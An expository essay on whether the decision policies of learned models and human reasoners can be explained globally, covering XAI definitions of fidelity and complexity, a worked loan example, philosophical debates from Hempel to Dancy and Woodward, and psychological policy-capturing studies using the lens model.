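# Global explanations of decisions: can human reasoners or learned models be explained as a whole?

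## What is the difference between a local and a global explanation?

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to make the outputs of machine learning models understandable to people, and they distinguish between local and global explanations. A local explanation says why a decision-maker gave a particular output for a particular case, such as why a bank's model refused one applicant. A global explanation says how the decision-maker decides across the whole range of cases in its intended use, such as how the model sorts applicants in general, and is short enough to grasp. The distinction also applies to human decision-makers, since we can ask why a judge made a particular ruling or how she decides cases in general.

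Local and global explanations both describe a decision policy, which is the full mapping from possible cases to decisions, whether or not anyone can state it. Every trained model has a decision policy, because it returns some output for any input it can take. It is much less obvious that every decision policy can be described in a way a person could understand.

The machine learning usage settled at the end of the 2010s. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, called a model globally interpretable when a person can follow the reasoning that leads to every possible outcome, and locally interpretable when a person can understand only the reasons for a single decision. They found that most of the work they reviewed did not make clear which kind of interpretability it offered. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in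 Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, wrote that users want global explanations of how a system works while they are learning it, and local explanations of why it did what it did once they are using it.

### Faithful on a region, and short

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) looks for short sets of logical rules that imitate neural networks, and it gives the neatest definitions of local and global explanations. In these definitions, f is the decision policy, A is a region of possible cases, and T is a candidate explanation, such as a list of rules. The error L(T, f, A) measures how badly T imitates f on the cases in A. The complexity Ω(T) measures how much a reader has to take in, for example the number of rules or the depth of a decision tree. T is an explanation of f on A if its error is within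 a small tolerance ε of the lowest error that any candidate achieves on A, and its complexity is at most a threshold κ.

Local and global explanations differ only in the choice of A. For a local explanation of a case x\*, A is a ball around x\*, meaning all cases within some radius r of x\*. For a global explanation, A is the task-relevant region, for instance all the inputs on which people intend to use f.

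Low error is more commonly called high fidelity. Fidelity is how often, or how closely, an explanation's predictions match the decision-maker's outputs on a stated set of cases. It differs from accuracy, which compares predictions with the truth. If a loan model wrongly refuses people who would have repaid, an explanation with perfect fidelity predicts those refusals.

Taken literally, the error condition is weaker than it looks, because it compares T with the other candidates rather than directly with f. If all the candidates are crude, the least crude one passes, however often it mispredicts f's output. So a claim to have explained a model globally is worth little unless it reports the explanation's fidelity as a number, measured on a stated set of cases.

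What counts as a global explanation also depends on which cases it must cover. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, define a global approximation as one that covers all possible datapoints, which is much harder than covering the intended use. Guidotti and colleagues mention images, such as white static, that look meaningless to people but that image classifiers label as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. An explanation of such a classifier has to cover this behaviour if it applies to every possible arrangement of pixels, but not if it is restricted to ordinary photographs.

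A local explanation has to cover less of a model's behaviour than a global one, but it can still be wrong. One difficulty is choosing how large a neighbourhood around the input to explain. There is no natural distance between two loan applications, for example, and a wide neighbourhood can give a different answer from a narrow one. In their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out that different local methods may approximate the model over different neighbourhoods and with different measures of error. They reproduce an example in which several methods scored the words of one text for their influence on a model's judgement of its sentiment. The average rank correlation between the methods was 0.01, about what randomly shuffled lists would give.

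Then there is simplicity. Without it every model would already have a perfect global explanation, namely itself. A complete list of a neural network's weights reproduces the network's outputs without a single error, and a reader learns nothing from it. Mucsányi and colleagues put this case at one extreme of a trade-off: sound by definition, and not interpretable. A lookup table is no better. Suppose a credit model takes twenty yes-or-no features. Its table has 2^20 rows, a little over a million, and somebody who read one row per second without sleeping would finish in twelve days. That reader would have seen every decision and would still be unable to say how the model decides. (A model that consists of three short rules is another matter. It really is its own global explanation.)

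A simple mathematical form doesn't guarantee that people can understand a model either. A linear model only adds up weighted features, but Mueller and colleagues say that one with hundreds of weights would be "minimally explainable to a human". According to psychological research cited by Koriche and Bounia (2026) in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, people can handle at most four or five interacting variables. The number of values per variable also matters, since five features with four values each make 1,024 combinations. Counting rules or features is a rough measure of what people can understand. In their survey, Guidotti and colleagues found no work that ran real experiments on how long a person takes to understand an explanation.

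Whether a decision-maker has a global explanation depends on how much error we accept and how long the explanation may be. Every decision-maker has one if we allow enough error or enough length.

### A loan rule with two features

A simplified version of a loan example from Koriche and Bounia shows how much local and global explanations can differ. Each applicant's income is high or low with equal probability, and so is their debt, independently of income. The model grants a loan only to applicants with high income and low debt, so it approves one applicant in four.

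Suppose the model refuses an applicant with low income and would do so whatever their debt. For this applicant, income is a sufficient feature set, meaning a set of features whose values fix the decision whatever the other features are. "Low income" is therefore a short, accurate and complete local explanation.

Does income also explain the model as a whole? Koriche and Bounia score a set of features by drawing two cases at random that agree on those features and asking how often the two get the same decision. They call this probability global relevance. Half of the time the shared income is low, and then the model refuses both applicants. The other half of the time the shared income is high, each applicant's fate hangs on debt, and the two decisions match with probability one half. That gives

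0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

If the two applicants match on both features, the model always makes the same decision for both, and the score is 1. If they don't have to match on either feature, the model grants both loans or refuses both with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 0.625. Knowing the income therefore raises the score from 0.625 to 0.75, a third of the way to 1.

The global score is the average of the local scores. Each row of the table is one type of applicant, and all four types are equally common. The last four columns give the chance that another randomly chosen applicant who shares the stated features gets the same decision.

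| Income | Debt | Decision | Shares nothing | Shares income | Shares debt | Shares both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Granted | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| High | High | Refused | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Low | Refused | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Low | High | Refused | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

A single feature fully explains each refusal, but it is not the same feature for every applicant. The applicant with high income and high debt was refused because of debt, and "it was your income" would be false. For the applicant with low income and high debt, either feature explains the refusal. No single feature explains the successful application, because it takes both to guarantee approval. The explanations differ because the features interact, meaning that the effect of one on the decision depends on the value of the other. Debt ​has no effect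 when income is low but decides the outcome when income is high.

Relevance and fidelity measure different things, and the same example shows why it matters which one is used. As a simplified version of the model, the rule "grant whenever income is high" gets three of the four types right, so its fidelity is 0.75. The rule "refuse everyone" has the same fidelity, although it uses no features at all. When one decision is much more common than the other, a seemingly high fidelity may reflect only that imbalance.

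When a model has only two features, an explanation can avoid this problem by using both. This is harder with real models. Koriche and Bounia trained a small neural network on a public credit dataset with twenty features, reduced each feature to a yes-or-no test, and searched for the best three. These were whether the applicant has no checking account, whether the loan's duration is above 18, and whether savings are below 100. Two applicants who agree on all three still get different predictions with probability 0.247.

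Even that figure depends on the choice of hypothetical applicants. The calculation draws every feature independently of the others, which the paper lists as a limitation. In its results for COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, the best three tests include both "age over 31" and "age category less than 25", and independent draws will sometimes produce a person who passes both. An explanation can therefore fit a range of cases very well even though some of those cases are impossible.

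### Between one case and all of them

The statement "The model refuses everyone with low income" applies to half the applicants in the example and is true of every applicant in that half. An explanation like this, which covers a stated subset of cases rather than one case or all of them, is called regional.

Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between how simple an approximation is, how accurate it is, and how large a domain it covers. Regional explanations cover a smaller domain so that they can stay simple and accurate. Similarly, Newtonian mechanics is good enough for most everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Engineers can rely on it because they know roughly where it stops working. Mittelstadt and colleagues hold that anyone given an approximation of a model also needs to know where it is reliable and where it fails.

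Some methods look for the regions automatically. *GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) divides the space of possible inputs into parts and fits an interpretable model in each. It criticizes existing global methods because their results are often either too simple to trust or too complicated to read. The subtitle of *Regional Explanations* (2026) presents the middle case as a bridge between local and global measures of a variable's importance. The word "regional" is not quite settled, though. The survey *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) divides interpretability into global and local, and describes local interpretability as understanding "individual regional predictions".

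Regional explanations can add up to a global one when there are few regions and anyone can tell which region a case belongs to. In the loan example, the model always refuses applicants with low incomes and decides by debt for those with high incomes, and these two rules cover everyone. With ten thousand regions, the collection would be only slightly shorter than a lookup table of every applicant's decision.

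Regions are also useful because one overall fidelity figure can hide where the errors fall. If a rule matches a model on 99% of cases, its errors might be scattered more or less at random, or it might be wrong about every member of some small group. Guidotti and colleagues recommend looking at the exceptions, the cases that fit a rule's conditions but get the other outcome. They remark that researchers hardly ever do this, even though the exceptions can be more informative than the rule.

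### Four things "explaining the whole" can mean

People who ask for a global explanation of a model may want different things, and a good answer to one request can be useless for another.

The most modest global explanation lists which features matter. For the loan model, the list is "income and debt", which is correct but doesn't show whether high debt helps or hurts. Koriche and Bounia say explicitly that their explanations are of this kind. They give three tests whose outcomes, whatever they are, suffice on average to determine the prediction. A correct list of features can also mislead. Guidotti and colleagues describe a program that screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London in the 1970s and 1980s. Ethnicity was not among its inputs, but the program still lowered the chances of ethnic minority applicants by using surnames and places of birth.

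A surrogate model goes further. It is a simpler model fitted to imitate the outputs of a person or a complex model, and unlike a feature list it yields a prediction for every case. Guidotti and colleagues reserve the name "model explanation" for this task, and treat plots of how the output varies with the inputs as a separate one, "inspection". The definitions from Fossemò and colleagues are definitions of surrogates. (How well the various methods of building summaries and surrogates do on trained models is a matter for a later section.)

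A surrogate describes only outputs. Suppose three programs follow the loan rule. One checks income first, another checks debt first, and the third looks up the answer in a stored table. Their decision policy is identical, so one surrogate fits all three with perfect fidelity, and it can't be used to identify which one is running. That requires a mechanistic explanation, which describes the internal steps that produce the outputs. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly distinguish how a model functions from how it behaved. A mechanistic explanation can also be short. Mucsányi and colleagues' textbook uses the SIR model of epidemics as its example of global explainability. The model is a few differential equations in which two rates govern how people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. Anyone who knows the equations can work out what would happen if a rate changed.

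People also seem to want mechanisms. Mueller and colleagues report that people judge explanations to be better when they include one. For example, saying that visitors to a museum's portrait gallery are more likely to donate gives no mechanism, but adding that looking at faces stimulates pro-social feelings does.

Finally, someone may want a statement of the reasons that the decision-maker takes to count in favour of a decision, such as "We refuse people on low incomes because they more often fail to repay." This statement can be wrong because the claim about repayment is false or because the lender does not in fact decide by income. Mueller and colleagues draw a similar distinction between explanation and justification in their history of the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. The early programs presented their rules as explanations, users found this inadequate, and developers turned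 to arguments for why a particular decision was sound. Such arguments helped people to accept the systems, but Mueller and colleagues warn that they can do more to persuade people than to help them understand. When the statement comes from the decision-maker, whether a person or a model, it is a self-report and needs checking against the decision policy like any other account.

### A judge's ruling and a judge's policy

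All of this also applies to people, with some complications. Suppose a judge refuses bail to a defendant who has missed two earlier hearings. "He missed two hearings" may be a good local explanation of the ruling. The judge's decision policy is how she would rule on every bail application that could come before her, including ones that never will. A global explanation of the judge would be a short description of that policy, and it might take any of the forms above: the factors that influence her, a formula that predicts her rulings, an account of her thought process, or the principles she would cite.

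Human reasoners are harder to explain globally than models, mostly because we have less access to them. An engineer can run a model on a million invented cases overnight and compare its outputs with those of a surrogate, but nobody can do that with a judge. She may also rule differently on the same file on two different days, in which case her policy assigns the file a probability rather than a verdict. If she would refuse bail on a given file eight times out of ten, her inconsistency would prevent any rule that names one outcome for that file from being right about her more than 80% of the time.

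Fossemò and colleagues face the access problem when they try to explain people's tastes in recipes. They treat a person's taste as an unknown function that takes two recipes and returns the preferred one, or a tie. Their dataset has 100 recipes, which makes 4,950 possible pairs, but they have each of their 54 participants' answers for only 210. They acknowledge that so small a sample cannot show whether a set of rules matches the person's tastes on the other pairs. In the main experiments they therefore train a neural network on the person's answers and fit the rules to the network, which they can query as often as they like. This measures how faithful the rules are to the network, so where the network predicts the person's preferences wrongly, the most faithful rules will make the same errors.

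## Does explaining one decision presuppose a general rule?

Some philosophers think that an explanation of a single decision already relies on a general rule. If they are right, explaining decisions one at a time doesn't avoid the difficulty of explaining a judge or a hiring panel as a whole. Anyone who can explain particular decisions would already have at least part of a global explanation, even if they hadn't noticed it.

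*Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people might explain their own judgements to AI systems, describes someone who selects job candidates and explains one choice by saying that the candidate has a PhD and publishes a lot. On another occasion, the same person cites extensive industrial experience and large grant income. Dix and colleagues treat both explanations as local criteria, which typically work only for similar cases. To simplify, suppose a panel appoints Ruth because of her doctorate. Some months later it appoints Omar because of his industrial experience, over a rival with a doctorate. Can both explanations be true, and do they commit the panel to any rule?

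### The covering-law argument

The argument that explaining one decision presupposes a general rule goes back to Carl Hempel, a German-American philosopher of science who set out the covering-law model of explanation in the 1940s. On this model, we explain an event by deriving it from a general law and the particular circumstances, which shows that the event was to be expected. For example, we can explain why a balloon swelled by saying that all gases expand when heated and that somebody heated the gas in the balloon. Hempel also allowed statistical laws, which make an event probable instead of certain, and he thought that explanations of human actions need laws as much as explanations of physical events do.

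Applied to a loan, the argument runs as follows.

1. "The lender refused her because her income was low" explains the refusal only if her low income gave grounds for expecting it.
2. Her low income gives such grounds only if some generalization links low income to refusal.
3. A generalization of this kind covers other applicants besides her.
4. So the explanation of her refusal depends on a claim about how the lender decides other cases.

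People seldom state a general rule when they explain a decision. Hempel called such incomplete explanations "explanation sketches" and held that completing them means supplying the missing laws.

Even if every step of the argument is sound, its conclusion is fairly weak. Every decision may fall under some rule without one rule covering all decisions, just as everyone has a mother but nobody is the mother of everyone. A rule about applicants with low income is only a regional explanation. Another refusal may depend on a different rule, and the argument doesn't show that the full set of rules is short.

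The hiring example casts doubt on the second premise. The rule "The panel appoints whoever has a doctorate" would cover Ruth's appointment, but Omar's refutes it. A defender of Hempel can add conditions, perhaps that the panel goes by doctorates for research posts and by industrial experience for applied ones. That may well be true, but the next surprising appointment may require another condition. Until the list of conditions is complete, nobody has the law on which the explanation of Ruth's appointment supposedly depends, yet we already seem to understand perfectly well why she got the job.

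A true generalization does not always explain the cases it covers. Suppose a lender refuses people with low incomes and never looks at addresses, and everyone on one street has a low income. Then "The lender refuses everyone on that street" is true and lets us predict the next refusal, but the street is not the reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports wide agreement that Hempel's model, at least in its deductive form, is misguided.

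### Davidson: a law, but not one about reasons

In *Essays on Actions and Events*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (2001) accepts that causal explanations involve laws but denies that the laws have to be about reasons. Two of the collected papers, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) and "Mental Events" (1970), bear on Hempel's argument.

In the 1963 paper Davidson argues that reasons are causes. Someone who acts for a reason wants or values something and believes that the action will serve it, and this pair of attitudes causes the action. He uses causation to explain the word "because", since a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose that Ruth is an old friend of the panel's chair. The chair thinks highly of doctorates and would also like to help a friend, so she has two reasons to vote for Ruth. If she voted for Ruth because of the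 doctorate, that reason differs from the other in having caused the vote. Davidson adds that people can be wrong about which of two motives moved them, particularly when one is more flattering.

Causal claims seem to imply laws. David Hume defined a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. Davidson points out that this can mean two things. On a strong reading, "A caused B" implies a law stated in the terms we used to describe A and B. On a weak reading, it implies only that a law connects A and B under some true descriptions, perhaps quite different from ours.

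He illustrates the difference with a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, that causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. The event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but nobody should look for a law about page numbers. A law about hurricanes and catastrophes is hardly more promising, because the laws that would predict the damage precisely would use neither concept.

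The second premise of the covering-law argument needs the strong reading, but Davidson thinks only the weak one fits most causal explanations. We can see a rock break a window without knowing which blows break which windows. Similarly, the laws behind Ruth's appointment may belong to neurology, chemistry or physics. The next candidate couldn't learn what the panel looks for from a law about neurons, however general.

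In 1963 Davidson argued against starting from a rough rule about doctorates and gradually improving it. He pointed out that what looks afterwards like *the* reason was, at the time, one consideration among many. A theory that predicted actions would have to weigh all the competing desires and beliefs against each other, and refining what to expect from a single desire would not accomplish this.

"Mental Events" goes further and argues that there are no strict laws for predicting and explaining mental events, which for Davidson include decisions and intentional actions. We cannot attribute beliefs one at a time. Suppose a man is asked whether there is life on Mars and says "yes." His answer shows that he believes it only if he understands English, meant to answer the question, and so on, and each of these conditions involves another mental state. We interpret him by looking for an overall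 pattern in which he is largely consistent and reasonable, and we revise our view of his beliefs as we learn more. Physics has no such standard of reasonableness, so Davidson concludes that no strict law can connect mental descriptions to physical ones. He also thinks there are no strict laws in purely mental terms, because too much that affects the mind is not itself mental. On this view, someone who knew the entire physical history of the world might still be unable to predict or explain a single decision, described as a decision.

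Davidson admits that his argument is not a proof, and it concerns only strict laws. He accepts rough generalizations about people and thinks they often give us good reason to expect similar cases to follow the same pattern. A global explanation may contain some error, so his argument does not rule out a formula that predicts a panel's choices nine times out of ten.

The other half of his position, the assumption that every causal relation falls under a strict law, is also disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, the philosopher John McDowell regarded this assumption as in effect another dogma of empiricism, and thought that even a minimal materialism can do without it. If McDowell is right, Ruth's explanation may not imply a strict law, and even less of Hempel's argument holds.

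Either way, both hiring explanations can be true. When the panel chose Ruth, it wanted a good researcher and took her doctorate as a sign that she was one, but it wanted something else when it chose Omar.

### Dancy: reasons that change with the context

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. He calls this view holism about reasons. Suppose you borrow a book from a friend. Normally that is a reason to return it to her. But if you discover that she stole it from the library, Dancy thinks you no longer have any reason to return it to her, rather than a reason that is outweighed by the library's claim.

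In the book case a reason disappears, but in other cases a reason for doing something becomes a reason against it. *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, a commentary on his work, gives the example of willingly telling a Gestapo agent the truth, which would be regrettable even if he only wanted to know the time.

Holists have terms for how this happens, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a funny remark. A remark's humour can be a reason to make it. An appreciative audience *enables* that reason, meaning that the humour would be no reason without such an audience. If the remark is offensive, that may *defeat* the reason, and an overly sombre mood may *intensify* it. In the book example, the theft is a defeater.

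Holism fits the hiring example well. Omar's years in industry count in his favor for an applied post, but for a post in pure theory they might suggest that he would soon get bored and leave. So the panel can cite a doctorate in Ruth's case and set it aside in Omar's without contradicting itself. Psychologists have also found in experiments that the weight people give a reason shifts with the context.

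Dancy is a particularist, who denies that morality is fundamentally a matter of principles. The strongest defensible version of this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is that some moral principles may exist but rational moral thought in no way depends on a supply of them.

Holism alone doesn't rule out a general rule. The simplified loan model is holistic, because income and debt interact, yet two short rules describe its whole policy. Similarly, the rule "Return what you borrow, unless the lender stole it" covers the case of the borrowed book. Dancy replies that if reasons are holistic, true moral principles would be "cosmic accidents". That may be true in ethics, but a lender's rule need not be an accident, because somebody may have written it into the software.

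Another way to resist holism is to build the context into the reason. On this view, your reason for returning a book is that you borrowed it *from its rightful owner*, and this always counts in favor of returning it. But reasons of this kind tend to get longer as we find more circumstances that matter. If we keep adding circumstances, the same reason will seldom apply to two cases, and eventually each "general" reason will describe a single decision, like an entry in the lookup table.

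### Could anyone learn a policy without a pattern?

To rule out a global explanation, a particularist needs a stronger claim than holism, namely that no finite set of rules captures all the cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* traces the appeal of particularism to the frequency of exceptions and of exceptions to exceptions. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) begins with such a case. We think somebody was wrong to break a promise. We then learn that this was the only way to save a life, and change our minds. When we find out that many more people died because of the broken promise, we return to our first judgement.

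Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith can accept holism. They argue that these changes of mind respond to descriptive facts, such as who promised what and who died, and that people learn to respond in this way. Everyone learns the word "right" from a finite number of examples and then applies it to new acts. If right acts had nothing in common that we could describe without moral words, a learner could not use the examples to judge the next case. Since people can apply the word to new acts, right acts must share some pattern.

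If cases differ in twenty yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible cases, and a learner who has studied a thousand of them has seen about 0.1%. If every verdict had been decided by a coin toss, the learner could memorize those thousand verdicts but would have only an even chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Anyone who reliably does better on new cases has picked up some regularity.

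Dancy replies, roughly, that people can learn a skill from cases without learning a rule. Smith (2006) reports in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* that Dancy accepts that people can learn from particular cases how to proceed in new ones. A principle may then serve as a "reminder" of the kind of importance a feature can have. According to *The Contextual Nature of Cognition and Dancy's Moral Particularism*, Dancy's later work treats the ability to grasp reasons as primitive. The paper also objects that he says surprisingly little about how we change our minds when contexts change.

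Someone who assesses reasons well without following principles could still be predictable. In a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer imagines Gerry, who follows principles, and Patty, who assesses reasons well without them. To predict Patty, we need to know how such assessments usually go, just as we need to know Gerry's principles to predict him. The reviewer still thinks Gerry is easier to predict.

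The rejoinder shows that people needn't have a rule in mind, but there may still be one. Native speakers often hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say why, even though grammar has rules. To defeat the pattern argument, a particularist would have to show that right acts are "shapeless", meaning that nothing describable in non-moral terms unites them. Tsu defends this thesis against Jackson, Pettit and Smith in *Shapelessness and predication*, but it is still hard to see how anyone could learn to recognize a completely shapeless class.

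The pattern argument is therefore fairly strong, but we can learn little from it about how simple the pattern is. People and neural networks can recognize a familiar face from new angles, although nobody can write down a short rule for doing it. A complete list of a network's weights describes the pattern but is no use to a reader.

The argument also shows a pattern only in the cases where learners succeed. Some philosophers in this debate think of moral wisdom as a skill that may fail in completely new circumstances. A hiring panel might likewise be consistent about the kinds of candidates it usually sees but erratic about others.

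### Woodward: rules with a limited range

The philosopher James Woodward takes a position between Hempel's and Dancy's in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He holds that a generalization can explain without being an exceptionless law, provided that it is invariant. A generalization is invariant if it would still hold when we intervened to change the things it relates, at least within some range. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it until the force is too great. This rule explains why a small weight stretched the spring by two centimetres, even though the rule fails for heavy weights.

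Invariance also excludes regularities that merely happen to hold. If everyone on a street has a low income, moving a family off that street would not change the lender's decision. Raising the family's income might change it, and for an applicant with low income and low debt, a higher income would turn the refusal into an approval.

If an applicant has low income and high debt, low income is a sufficient feature set for the refusal, but raising the income alone would change nothing because the debt would still lead to a refusal. To see that income matters here, we have to ask how it would affect the decision if the debt were low. A feature can therefore guarantee a decision even when changing that feature alone would not help the applicant.

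In the hiring example, Woodward's approach lets us test the two explanations separately. We ask whether Ruth would have got the research post with the same record but no doctorate, and whether Omar would have got the applied post without his years in industry. If both would have been rejected, both explanations are good, and neither has to hold for the other kind of post. Each explanation can presuppose a rule that covers only cases very close to the actual one. At a minimum, Ruth's covers two versions of her application, one with the doctorate and one without.

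People usually want somewhat more generality than that. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, argue that a practical explanation must be relevant to the purpose of the question, let the hearer act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true. Although none of these conditions mentions a law, a candidate who lost to Ruth can use the explanation "she had a doctorate" only if doctorates will also count next time.

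### From having a policy to stating it

Dix and colleagues note that someone who gives two different explanations can be asked about difficult cases in which the two criteria would lead to different outcomes. For example, a post might be half research and half applied, with one candidate who has a doctorate and another who has industrial experience. The explanations of the earlier appointments don't determine who will get the post. The panel will still choose someone, or choose each candidate with some probability, so its decision policy covers this case, and a global explanation would have to cover it too.

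The panel's policy may be impossible to state briefly. Suppose the panel's answer depends on twenty yes-or-no facts about the candidate and the post. A policy assigns a yes or a no to each of the 1,048,576 combinations, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible policies. But there are fewer than 2^1,000,000 descriptions shorter than a million bits. Even if each described a different policy, they would cover fewer than one policy in 2^48,576. Almost all the policies therefore need a description of at least a million bits, or 125,000 characters of plain text.

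Real panels don't choose their policies at random from this set. The pattern argument gives us good reason to believe that anything a person or machine has learned from examples, and can apply to new cases, is much more regular than a typical policy in the set. But a policy can take far fewer than a million bits to describe and still be far too long to fit on a page. To find out how simple a particular panel's policy is, we would have to collect its decisions and see how well a short rule predicts them.

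## Can a formula reproduce an expert's judgements?

Psychologists have been fitting short rules to people's decisions since the 1950s. Their usual method, policy capturing, fits a statistical model to a person's judgements to describe how that person weighs the evidence. The model is nearly always a weighted sum, which is short, so whether it counts as a global explanation of the person depends mainly on its fidelity.

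A formula can reproduce an expert's judgements surprisingly well. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) looked back on ten years of research and wrote that, for many common clinical decisions, a weighted sum predicts an expert's judgements about as well as the expert's own consistency allows.

### From a stack of files to a formula

Suppose we want to capture how one member of a hiring panel rates applicants. We first give her many files, say 200, and ask her to rate each applicant from 1 to 10.

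Then we code the cues, which are the pieces of information in the file that she could use. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) requires every file to contain the same cues, as numbers or categories, and each cue to run from less to more of something. These conditions exclude the impression an applicant makes in an interview. Hoffman accepted this loss because nobody can work out how a judge combines information without knowing what information she had.

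The third step is a linear regression, which finds the weights that bring the weighted sum as close as possible to her ratings. The result might be

predicted rating = 3 + 0.2 × publications + 0.1 × years in industry.

An applicant with ten publications and five years in industry would score 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5. The formula for a colleague who cared more about industry would have different weights.

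Finally, we test the formula on files that we didn't use to fit it. A formula with eleven weights and a constant can match almost any twelve ratings perfectly, even ratings produced by rolling dice, so we need new files to tell whether it captures her policy.

The weights can mislead if they are read as a list of what matters to the judge. In an example that Hoffman takes from a statistics textbook, the judgements correlate at 0.4 with one cue and not at all with another, while the two cues correlate at 0.707 with each other. Regression gives the first cue a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of −0.57, as if the judge counted the second cue heavily against people. But Hoffman points out that the second weight would be the same if the judge had never seen that cue.

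Hoffman's remedy is to multiply each cue's weight by that cue's correlation with the judgements, then divide by the share of variance that the formula explains. In the example, this gives the first cue an importance of 1 and the second an importance of 0. But a judge who used the second cue to correct the first could produce the same correlations, and Hoffman's measure would then be wrong about her.

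### The lens model

Policy capturing needs only the cues and the judgements. If we also know how each case turned out, we can ask how good the judgements were and why. The standard tool is the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It treats the judgement and the outcome as two separate functions of the same cues, so researchers fit two weighted sums, one to the judge and one to the outcome. The lens model equation connects them:

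r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Every term in it is a correlation or comes from one:

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between her judgements and the outcomes.
- Rₑ is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes. (The e stands for environment.)
- Rₛ is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge. (The s stands for subject.)
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the judge's weights have much the same effect as the best weights.
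- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave over, meaning the part of the outcomes and the part of the judgements that the weighted sums fail to predict.

For anyone who wants to explain the judge, the important term is Rₛ, because it measures the formula's fidelity to her.

Goldberg applied the equation to judgements that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each of them read 861 psychiatric patients' profiles, made up of eleven scores from a personality questionnaire called the MMPI, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. All the patients already had a clear diagnosis of one or the other, which served as the outcome.

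On average, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Putting these into the equation gives

0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 + 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29.

The clinicians' actual average accuracy was 0.28. (The equation is exact for each clinician but only approximate for averages.) Their accuracy was low partly because even the best weighted sum of the scores reached only 0.46.

An Rₛ of 0.77 means that the formula accounts for 0.77², or 59%, of the variance in a typical clinician's ratings. The other 41% could arise because the clinician used the scores in a way that no weighted sum can express, or because the clinician was inconsistent. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, call Rₛ "response consistency", but the name is slightly misleading, because a clinician who consistently followed a nonlinear rule would also have an Rₛ below 1.

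C gives a partial answer. Random slips don't correlate with anything, so if C is clearly above zero, the formula has missed something in the judgements that is related to the outcome. It might be an interaction between cues, a cue that matters only when extreme, or a cue the researcher left out.

A C of zero is less informative. Suppose an interviewer always favours graduates of her own university, even though where people studied has nothing to do with how well they do the job. If the researcher hasn't coded the university, the formula misses a systematic part of her policy, and C stays at zero.

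### A formula that beats its own expert

Goldberg then compared the accuracy of each clinician with that of the clinician's formula. If a formula replaces the judge, Rₛ becomes 1, the second term of the equation becomes zero, and the accuracy is G·Rₑ. For the typical clinician that is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the clinician. The formula was more accurate for 86% of the 29 clinicians, even though Goldberg had fitted it only to their ratings, not to the diagnoses. When he fitted the formulas to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. The margins were small, about 0.02 or 0.03 on average.

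Goldberg's explanation is that clinicians get bored, tired and distracted, so they do not always apply their own strategy. A formula applies the same weights every time. This removes the clinician's slips along with any valuable departures from the weighted sum, and here the slips reduced accuracy more than those departures improved it.

The formulas' greater accuracy may be good for hospitals, but it is a problem if the formulas are meant to explain the clinicians. A perfect copy of a clinician would be exactly as accurate as the clinician. The formulas did better because they were imperfect copies, so their accuracy can't be evidence that they reproduce the clinicians' judgements.

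A formula can reproduce a group's average judgements more closely than an individual's. Goldberg averaged the 29 ratings of each profile and fitted a formula to the averages, and Rₛ rose from 0.77 to 0.89. Averaging cancels out clinicians' slips, but also some of the consistent differences between them, so a good formula for clinicians in general may be a poor one for a particular clinician.

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model studies from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks (249 in the published version, *Determinants of linear judgment*, 2008) and almost 320,000 judgements. The mean Rₛ was 0.80, which corresponds to 64% of the variance, but it ranged from 0.29 to 1.00. Mean accuracy was 0.64 for formulas and 0.55 for people.

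Most of the tasks were laboratory tasks with only two or three cues, so they poorly represent the judgements made in a psychiatric ward or a courtroom. Still, Rₛ was no lower in tasks with more than three cues, and it was 0.84 in field studies.

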